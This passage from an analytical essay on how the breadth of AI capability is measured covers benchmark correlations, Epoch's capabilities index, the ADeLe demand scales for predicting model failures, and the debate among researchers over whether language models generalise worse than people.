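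The objections to the human law matter more here because they also apply to Krakauer's periods. The psychologist Arthur Jensen pointed out that the scores of abler groups usually vary less, which leaves less variation for a general factor to explain. The tests may also be too easy for the abler group. In a 1995 experiment that Hernández-Orallo describes, the abler group received harder problems and the less able group easier ones. The law no longer held, and the abler group had the higher correlations.

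A similar experiment with language models would be straightforward. Researchers could test the models of 2024 and 2026 on the same subjects, giving each group its own tests, hard enough that the group's average score was about 50%, and then compare the correlations. They would need many more than seven models in each group, from more companies.

### Epoch's index and its sub-scores

Epoch AI puts the general factor to practical use in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. No model has to take them all, because models that took several benchmarks reveal which ones are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

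Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability and difficulty share an arbitrary scale, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the first ARC benchmark and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

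The index assumes that one number can summarize a model's abilities, whereas principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in benchmark scores one number explains. Epoch's sub-scores for mathematics and software partly test this assumption. Each sub-score keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the full index but recalculates every model's capability using only benchmarks in that field. Lee compares two leading models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

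| Model | Overall index | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

Astra is ahead overall but behind in software, so a single ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for programming. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's two sub-scores equals about five months of progress. The 90% interval for an earlier model, o3, was about three points wide on the overall index. Sub-scores are less certain, because they can be based on as few as two benchmarks. The leading models seem to have real specialities, but these are small compared with the improvement they all share.

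The sub-scores compare a model with other language models, so they don't measure how even its abilities are. Astra's 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall index of 170. It doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense. A model with identical sub-scores has the usual profile for a language model, which may be very uneven by human standards. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also warns that the scaling makes every field appear to improve at the same long-term pace.

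### Correlation across models and evenness within one

The general factor has the same limitation. It describes the results of a group of systems on a set of tests, and it can be strong even if every system in the group is uneven. These two groups of invented models show how much correlation and evenness can differ.

| Group | Model | Reading | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | F | 75 | 25 |
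| 1 | G | 90 | 40 |
| 2 | H | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | I | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | J | 52 | 50 |

In group 1, reading and drawing have a correlation of 1, so one number captures all the differences between the models. But every model is 50 points worse at drawing than at reading. In group 2 the correlation is −1, although each model is almost equally good at both. The general factor could therefore weaken while every model's abilities became more even, if the models still differed in which abilities were stronger, so a weaker factor would not show that individual models had become less general.

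Neither measure covers tasks outside its set of tests. Krakauer's five core benchmarks all consist of written problems with easily checked answers, and they are popular enough that developers have good reason to train for all of them. That alone could make the scores rise together. Epoch AI accepts that its index may overestimate some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks.

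The shared pattern does not always hold on other tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is far behind the GPT-5 models on most benchmarks, but it has a higher chess rating than any of them in the Lichess-based ranking. Including chess in Krakauer's data might have weakened the general factor without any change in the models.

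## Can measured abilities predict performance on a new task?

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but someone about to give a model a task wants to know whether it will fail. A useful profile of a model's abilities should predict which tasks the model will get wrong, so prediction is a good test of any measure of breadth.

An average score can't predict performance on a new task. DeepSeek R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. From that number alone, we would have to give every AIME problem, from the easiest to the hardest, the same 79.8% chance of success.

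### Adding easy questions

An average also depends on the mix of questions. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If the evaluators add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent, and it succeeds in all of them, its success rate rises to about 95% (1,050 of 1,100), though it is no better at navigating.

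Their remedy is to infer ability from the pattern of successes and failures. An evaluator lists the features that should make a trial harder, such as a smaller or more distant reward, and groups the trials by those features. Each group counts equally, so a thousand extra trials in the easiest group barely affect the result.

They applied this to the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition based on tests of animal intelligence, using 68 agents' results on 99 simple retrieval tasks. Two agents had similar success rates, but one did well when the reward was large and close, while the other failed unpredictably under all conditions. The first agent would be safer to use because its owner would know when to expect it to fail.

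The researchers also held back a quarter of the results and tried to predict them. Predictions based on each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. Adding the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent cut the error rate to 20.6%. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because the predictions from averages seem to have been drawn at random. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, randomly predicting success 70% of the time gives 42% errors, while always predicting success gives only 30%. The mean squared error, which is calculated from the predicted probabilities, fell only from 17.6% to 15.4%. The held-back trials were the same kind of task as the others, so this was not a test of prediction on new tasks.

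### Eighteen scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one simple skill to a wide range of written questions. Eleven of its 18 scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

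Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tie the levels to human performance in a supplement to the version published in *Nature*. Roughly, a question is at level 3 if an evaluator would have to ask 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one would get it right, and at level 4 if the evaluator would have to ask 10,000.

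In the first step, GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index of agreement where 0.7 is generally considered good.

The second step is to measure a model's abilities. For natural science, the researchers use only questions rated no higher on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

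Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Counting each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower that percentage below 40%. The model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

Measured abilities are less certain at the top of the scale. Few questions reach level 5, so the researchers assume that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in fitting the curve. Measured abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on that choice. The researchers also acknowledge in the supplement that the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the chosen benchmarks.

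In the third step, prediction, the researchers train a random forest (a program that combines many decision trees) for each model, using the question ratings and the model's raw results. The forest takes a new question's 18 ratings and the chance of guessing the answer, and estimates the probability that the model will be right. It doesn't use the ability scores.

### One question on all the scales

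The supplement gives the ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man.

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | applied science, which includes medicine |
| 4 | natural science |
| 3 | verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, time needed |
| 1 | verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
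| 0 | forming concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science |

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula for comparing abilities with demands:

Chance of success on one scale = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

This gives 27% for applied science, 50% for natural science and at least 73% for everything else. If the model fails, a lack of applied-science knowledge is the most likely reason.

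To predict overall success, the researchers combine the 18 chances with the chance of a lucky guess. They use a mean from the same family as Fourati's, with an exponent of 0.25, which worked best. For a question with four answer options, the result is 77%, which seems too high when the model has only a 27% chance of meeting the hardest demand. Reducing its applied-science ability from 4 to 1 lowers the prediction only to 71%, because the other 18 numbers in the mean stay the same. The formula helps explain a failure, but it can badly overestimate the chance of success when a model has one serious weakness. A random forest can learn that one such weakness is enough to cause failure.

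### Prediction on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared their predictor with two others that work directly from the question's text. One is a small Llama model further trained for this purpose, and the other uses the average of numerical codes for the question's words.

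| Questions to predict | 18 scales and guessing | Trained Llama model | Word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. On familiar tasks, the scales did no better than the trained Llama model, though their predictor took four seconds to train and the Llama model took 300 hours. The scales did clearly better on new benchmarks, which are the closest the study comes to testing an unfamiliar task.

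Their score still fell by 0.09 on those benchmarks. It fell further for o1, the strongest model tested, from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly. This would be a bigger problem with the much stronger models of late 2026. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, acknowledges that the first version predates these models and is asking other researchers to help build new versions.

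Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the method's score of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks. If so, it isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct, and it doesn't apply to new tasks. The score for GPT-4o was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

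Some of this success has little to do with mental abilities. A predictor that used only how unusual a question is, how long it takes and the chance of guessing the answer scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The study also covers only written questions, so it can't show whether the scales would predict failures in longer work like Epoch AI's office tasks.

### What the benchmarks measured

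The ratings also show what each benchmark requires. One civil service examination is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also demand considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can't distinguish a moderately good model from a very good one.

The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they measure according to the ratings. The reported percentages match the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest at 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including questions from the SAT and LSAT, two American admissions tests. A benchmark can score low even if its questions require the claimed abilities, because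 measuring an ability well takes questions at a wide range of levels. For example, a test on which every question needed the same amount of logic would measure logic poorly, even though nobody could pass it without any.

These mismatches help explain why studies disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one, even though its ability is the same in both cases.

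### The 2026 cognitive framework

Ryan Burnell, the first author of *Not a Number*, also led Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight of its ten faculties are basic components of thinking:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and inhibition

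The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Each faculty is divided into narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information.

Burnell and colleagues want each faculty tested in several formats, with private questions and independent checks. The percentage of adults a system outperforms would show how it compares with people, but not which tasks it would fail. For example, a system could score higher than 60% of adults on attention tests and still miss things that nearly all adults notice.

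So far, the framework is a plan. The published profiles compare three invented systems with invented human scores. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack adequate tests, and are working with academics to develop some. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. For instance, they expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, but have not tested this.

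### Do human categories fit machines?

Like the AGI score, both frameworks draw heavily on human psychology, though the 18 scales also draw on research into animals and AI. The main objection is that machine abilities may divide differently, so a single ability in people could be several unrelated ones in a model, or the other way round. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. Even reading is hard to compare, because language models receive text directly, without having to see it.

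Predictions based on a scale of human difficulty could be very wrong. Bhatia's sliding-tile model failed on a board one move from the solution, even though such a scale would rate that board as extremely easy and predict success.

Zhou and colleagues reported that their general scales predicted model performance better than several alternatives. On familiar tasks, the scales scored 0.84. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, scored 0.66, as did a set of six common uses of language models. Asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 scored 0.73.

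This is good evidence that the scales are useful, but it only partly answers the objection. On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating scored 0.70 and the general scales scored 0.75. Since guessing scores 0.5, the single rating achieved about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. The alternatives were also all categories that people had devised, and none was based on where models fail, so the comparison can't show that categories derived from machines would predict worse.

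The usual way to derive such categories is factor analysis, which looks for patterns in many models' scores. The ADeLe Team argues that this is unreliable for AI. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, doesn't vary between models and so won't appear as a factor. The results can also change depending on which models and tests are included. One 2023 study found three factors in language models, and another from the same year found one.

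Yet the team also plays down the importance of its own categories. Discussing a different set of scales, from the OECD, it says the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which scales predict well for each model. The most useful scales do vary by model, with logical reasoning ranking second for the Llama models but outside the top ten for the DeepSeek ones. Predictions using only six of the 19 measures also scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost as high as those using the full set. If quite different sets of scales can predict about equally well, good predictions don't show that any one set matches the real divisions in a model's abilities.

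Questions that a model fails despite low ratings on every scale could help to reveal those divisions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed some questions whose main demand was only low or moderate. They suggest that other demands may have been near or beyond the model's limits, which would be compatible with the human scales. But if the failures shared a feature that no rubric covers, as the failures in Bhatia's puzzle did, the scales would be missing a division that matters for machines.

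## Is the generality gap real?

No study has directly measured whether language models' performance drops more than people's on tasks outside what each has practised, so the dispute over the generality gap rests partly on argument. Some researchers think the gap is real and fundamental, and others think it is real but closing. A third group objects that people are specialists too, and a fourth that AI abilities are too different from human abilities to be ranked against them. These views are partly compatible. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, holds two of them.

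### A basic difference in learning

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career.

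Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on all of them, so there is little reason to expect the skill to transfer to ordinary programming. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks with published tests in mind, which would explain why models score better on tests than their usefulness would suggest. His example is a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

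Sutskever accepts the objection that evolution gave people a head start, but only for vision and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but by the age of five they could probably already recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people still learn them reliably from far less material than models need. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

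One step in the inference is weak because a new skill can draw on old abilities. Programming, for example, uses language and planning, and people designed programming languages to suit human minds. Patel also asks what the second student was doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answers only that such students have "it". Sutskever calls the gap "super obvious" but offers no measurement of it.

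Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her argument on the kinds of mistakes models make. Her essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them slightly small. The answer is 190 because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Mitchell also warns against giving models exams designed for people. A bar exam may predict how well a person will practise law, but its designers assumed that test-takers had not memorised much of the internet.

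More broadly, she claims that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people but not in AI. This is too strong for whole subjects, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. It is more convincing for individual questions. In the experiment Reynolds describes, irrelevant text barely changed average scores but typically moved the score on a single question by nearly seven points.

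*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) makes a similar argument about individual tasks. It claims that a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and others close to them. Models look more general than that, it says, because nobody knows which solutions the data contain. Ruthenis argues that this differs from people being better in some domains than others, because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second.

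Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that training on the public web made models much broader than earlier systems, but further progress has been laborious. To improve a model in one area of medicine or finance, researchers find or generate data for that field, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and paraphrase what remains. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng contrasts this with a typical person, who has read and practised far less but can still handle a wider range of tasks.

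When a user brings a task that no training project covered, it matters whether the model's breadth came from one general ability or from many separate projects. On other tasks, the user may not care. Ng expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress, so his view is compatible with a gap that shrinks every year on the tasks people ask for most.

### Gains on new tests

In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reported that models reasoned badly when rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC's visual puzzles. All three examples are now much weaker evidence of a generality gap, which is the first argument that the gap is closing.

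- With the blocks, models failed almost completely when researchers disguised the problem by changing its words. Some versions used random strings that would have baffled people too. OpenAI's o1-preview later did much better on both the ordinary and the disguised problems, and the essay's author took this as significant evidence that models can reason generally.
- Some of the planning questions were faulty. A commenter found one whose official solution depended on a travel time that the question never gave.
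- On the first set of ARC puzzles, the leading model now scores 98.5%.

Some apparent failures of reasoning may also be failures of reliability, an argument the essay attributes to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of finishing a task that needs 15 correct steps is 0.95^15, or about 46%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 86%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. It shows how a small improvement per step can look like a new ability to handle long or unfamiliar tasks.

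The gains of 2026 were faster still. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, at least with the setup that preserves a model's reasoning. Some people at the leading companies had expected such gains. In December 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said a "minimal AGI" able to do many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

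People who think the gap is fundamental can reply that developers keep adding tasks to the training distribution. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, found that models had improved on what developers explicitly optimised, such as coding and vision, but not hugely on everything else. If developers are still doing this, the gap will close on each test soon after the test appears and remain open on tasks that nobody has tested yet.

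First scores on new kinds of test would help separate the two explanations. If models are becoming more general, they should do better on their first attempt at each new format than they did on the one before. The leading models started near zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March, which is evidence against this trend. A high score on the next unfamiliar format on the day it is released would be better evidence of a closing gap than any further gain on an old one.

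Most prominent statements of the pessimistic view predate the best results. Sutskever and Ruthenis made theirs in 2025, before the full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026. Sutskever said he had ideas about a better way to learn but could not discuss them. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that his company might soon reveal its first product, which could show whether those ideas work.

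In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* reported that Mitchell still regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and considers the methods for measuring it inadequate. This was a month before GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Mitchell also lists two papers for a December conference, one on evaluating the learning of new skills and the other on distinguishing competence from performance.

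Ruthenis made testable predictions. One was that longer reasoning would probably not "solve" mathematics, with the caveat that the other predictions might fail if it did. AI has since made major breakthroughs in mathematics, so that caveat now matters. Ruthenis also predicted that training on problems with checkable answers would not help much in fields where answers can't be checked. This has held up better, since the leading models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, mostly because of poor judgement. One commenter complained that the events that would change Ruthenis's mind amounted to AGI itself, which would make the view hard to refute before it stopped mattering.

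### People as specialists

LeCun rejects the idea that people set the standard for generality. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast in December 2025. He developed the argument two months later with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The average educated adult can plan, move around, think abstractly and do many other things. Humanity as a whole also seems able to specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what people do and then find that people have it. Evolution made us good at what our survival required. We find walking easy and chess hard, but chess was much easier to automate.

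Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He is extraordinary compared with other people but poor compared with an ordinary chess program, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They conclude that we call him good at chess only because people in general are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to the brain lacking the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves.

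Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis pointed out that people invented chess, and much else, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He also made the theoretical argument that brains approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation that any computer can. On this view, brains could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

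Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and would be irrelevant even if true. People have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

We can't tell from either theoretical argument whether people are more general than language models. Hassabis also counts today's AI models as approximate Turing machines, and an old laptop with unlimited extra memory would qualify too. A machine that could run any program might still be unable to learn most of them from experience. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* draws the same distinction for language models, whose design can in principle support general reasoning if they write out their steps, though training may not produce it. The reply from Goldfeder and colleagues applies too broadly to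 settle the question. Every finite system handles practically none of all possible problems, so that fraction can't distinguish a person from a language model, or either from Stockfish.

The Carlsen example shows a specialist gap between people and engines, but it does not show that Carlsen's abilities are narrow, since he can also drive, cook and learn a new card game. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a more moderate position and treats generality as a matter of degree. People are not universal, because they can't match the best chess programs, but they can learn far more kinds of things than Deep Blue could. The page also concedes that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

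Hassabis thinks human intelligence is general and LeCun doesn't, but both see an important gap between people and current AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Hassabis called current AI "nowhere near" human-level AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun argues that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent.

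### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as showing that no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem, and use it to argue that a definition of AGI that covers every computable task describes something impossible to build.

The theorem concerns search. A problem assigns a value to each of a finite number of options, and a method looks for a high value by trying the options one at a time. If A and B are any two methods that never try the same option twice, then:

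Average result of A over all possible problems = average result of B over all possible problems

Wolpert had proved a related result for prediction, which is easier to illustrate. Suppose a light flashes red or green four times, and a learner sees three flashes and predicts the fourth. The 16 possible sequences form eight pairs that differ only in the fourth flash. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right for one sequence in each pair and wrong for the other, so every learner gets exactly 8 of the 16 right. A learner that predicts red after three greens does as well as one that predicts green.

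The result depends on counting all 16 sequences equally. If a real light keeps its colour nine times out of ten, a learner that predicts the same colour again will be right 90% of the time, and one that predicts the opposite will be right 10% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this light because some sequences are more likely than others.

Counting every possible problem equally gives nearly all the weight to problems with no pattern. For example, 20 yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules that give a yes-or-no answer to every combination. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 computer programs are under a million bits long, so fewer than one rule in 2^48,000 can be written as a program even 5% shorter than a complete list of its answers. The only way to learn any of the other rules is to memorise its list, which nobody has a reason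 to do.

The tasks that people want done, by contrast, have regularities: objects keep their shape, sentences follow grammar, and arithmetic works the same way in a shop as in a laboratory. A learner that exploits these regularities can do well on a huge range of tasks and do worse only on patternless ones that never come up. By the theorem's standard, a system that could do every job on Earth would still be a specialist. Hassabis accepts something close to this, that any practical system must specialise to some degree in the kind of material it learns from.

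The theorem therefore doesn't rule out most of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise. They call one definition from Morris and colleagues unachievable with finite resources, but it covers most human cognitive tasks, not every computable task. Legg and Hutter's definition does include every computable environment, but it gives simple ones far more weight. Unequal weights allow some learners to outperform others on average. For example, a very basic learning program outscores Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure.

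Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists should outperform general systems because resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument holds if the tasks have nothing in common, but a system that learns to read once can use the skill in law, medicine and history. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they conflict.

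Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. They expect the combined system to lose to a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts of its own. This is a reasonable prediction about specialist gaps, but a system with one part for proteins and another for laundry would still count as general for anyone who needed both. Their argument is also not evidence that people would adapt to new tasks better or worse than such a system.

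### Strange intelligence and spiky people

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that people and AI systems belong on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and generality as the range of those goals and environments. Since there is no neutral way to list and weight all possible goals and environments, a system could score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and very differently on an equally plausible one.

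They call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange. A strange intelligence can be superhuman at one task and make an absurd mistake at a similar one because it works in a different way. Their example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier completely mislabel an object. A 2019 study found that classifiers making these mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, though critics have taken the mistakes as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

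Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task is not evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that a high IQ score is not evidence for it. This usefully corrects arguments from single examples, but it has less force against a pattern of failures across many tasks, which is what a generality gap would be. They also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If so, some comparisons of breadth give the same result under nearly every weighting, and researchers can check whether this is true of the comparison between people and language models.

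*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* gives a social explanation for why models' abilities look uneven. For most of history people were the only available workers, so societies divided work into jobs that suited people. A model that does badly in one of those jobs may lack general ability, or it may be a poor fit for a job designed around people. If AI agents became more numerous than people, employers would design jobs around the agents, and human abilities might look uneven instead. For example, if an ordinary job involved reading 4,000 contracts overnight in 40 languages and telephoning one client in the morning, most people would handle the call well but fail at the reading.

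A commenter objects that some goals don't depend on how a society arranges its jobs, such as building a one-gigawatt power plant. People can do this without language models, but the reverse isn't true, even if the models have robots for the physical work. The author accepts some difference in generality but expects it to look much smaller with better tools, since people have had millennia to develop tools and institutions that make up for their weaknesses, and developers have had only a few years to do the same for AI agents. At the power plant, the author expects agents to be held back by weaknesses that include poor vision, failure to use or create tools, and repeating an approach that isn't working.

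Calling AI "jagged" means that its performance differs greatly between tasks that people find similar, so the term depends on human judgments of similarity. A pocket calculator computes 7 × 8 and the product of two 12-digit numbers in the same way, but most people can do only the first in their heads. If tasks were grouped by how a calculator handles them, human ability would look very jagged. This weakens Ruthenis's claim that human ability is smoother, since people also decided which tasks count as similar.

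But some inconsistency doesn't depend on which tasks people consider similar. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbers and wording of competition problems but not the calculation, models' scores fell by 7 to 14 points. A solver that relied entirely on the method would not have lost those points, however different its intelligence was from ours. The result would be stronger evidence of a gap if people had attempted the same problems, because students who have memorised old competition papers might lose points too.

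### Where the positions part

The positions differ partly over whether using tools counts as generality. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend for miles, but people have gone faster and deeper in machines. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as evidence that human minds are versatile, and Hassabis says the same of the Boeing 747. Goldfeder and colleagues judge Carlsen on how he plays without a computer. Since a person or a language model can win at chess just by running Stockfish, inventing tools is a better sign of generality than using them, and people are far ahead of models at inventing them. But no individual invented the airliner. It is the achievement of a civilisation, so comparing it with what one model does in an afternoon is unfair.

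They also differ over whether to measure learning or present skill. Sutskever says that "a human being is not an AGI" because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning. Goldfeder and colleagues, who also deny that people are general, want to judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks, which puts them closer to Sutskever than their views of human generality suggest. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* argues that fast learning matters less for a system that developers can train once and copy. If training a model for a task costs $1 million and people use it ten million times, the training costs ten cents per use. A quick learner is far more valuable for a task that comes up only once.

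Another disagreement is over who chooses the tasks. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, ARC Prize defines AGI both as a system that learns as efficiently as a person and as the point when nobody can find any more problems that people can do and AI can't. The second definition considers only tasks on which people succeed, so a model's advantages never count. Under the reverse definition, people would be general only if nobody could find a task that AI can do and they can't, and they have not met that standard since the first pocket calculators. A fair comparison would draw tasks from both lists, or from a source not shaped by either side's strengths.

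Finally, the positions depend on how much practice people and models are assumed to have had. In the same interview, ARC Prize's representative says that people "don't really have training data" apart from what evolution gave them, so learning to speak English or drive a car falls outside it. But a child hears English for years before speaking it well, and a learner driver has lessons. A language model has read far more than any person, while an adult has spent decades handling objects and dealing with other people, so either can look like the novice depending on which experience is counted. It would be easy to give both the same ten hours with a new game, but that would equalise only a small part of their experience.

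## What do relay races and other analogies capture?

Part of the dispute over generality concerns how tasks fit together. A relay race can represent either several specialists dividing a job between them or one worker who has to complete a long series of steps.

### Specialists sharing the legs

A hypothetical race has four legs, over road, sand, stairs and mud. In a team of four specialists, each runs one leg in 10 seconds, and the team loses 1 second at each of the three handovers. A single all-rounder takes 12 seconds on every leg but has no handovers.

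Team: 4 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 43 seconds

All-rounder: 4 × 12 = 48 seconds

The team wins, but only because its handovers are quick. If each one took longer than about 2.7 seconds, the all-rounder would win.

Suppose the organisers replace the mud with a stretch of water and nobody on the team can swim. The team can't finish, however fast it is on the other legs, while the all-rounder finishes if they can swim at all. Stockfish is in the team's position when someone asks it to write a letter.

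The all-rounder lost by five seconds because of specialist gaps, so we can't infer anything about a generality gap from the defeat. To find one, we would have to compare how much two all-rounders slow down on unfamiliar ground.

The arithmetic also depends on the race being divided into four legs. Race organisers mark these out in advance, but much real work doesn't divide so cleanly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps, with teams of agents given the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step limited the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

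### What passes between the runners

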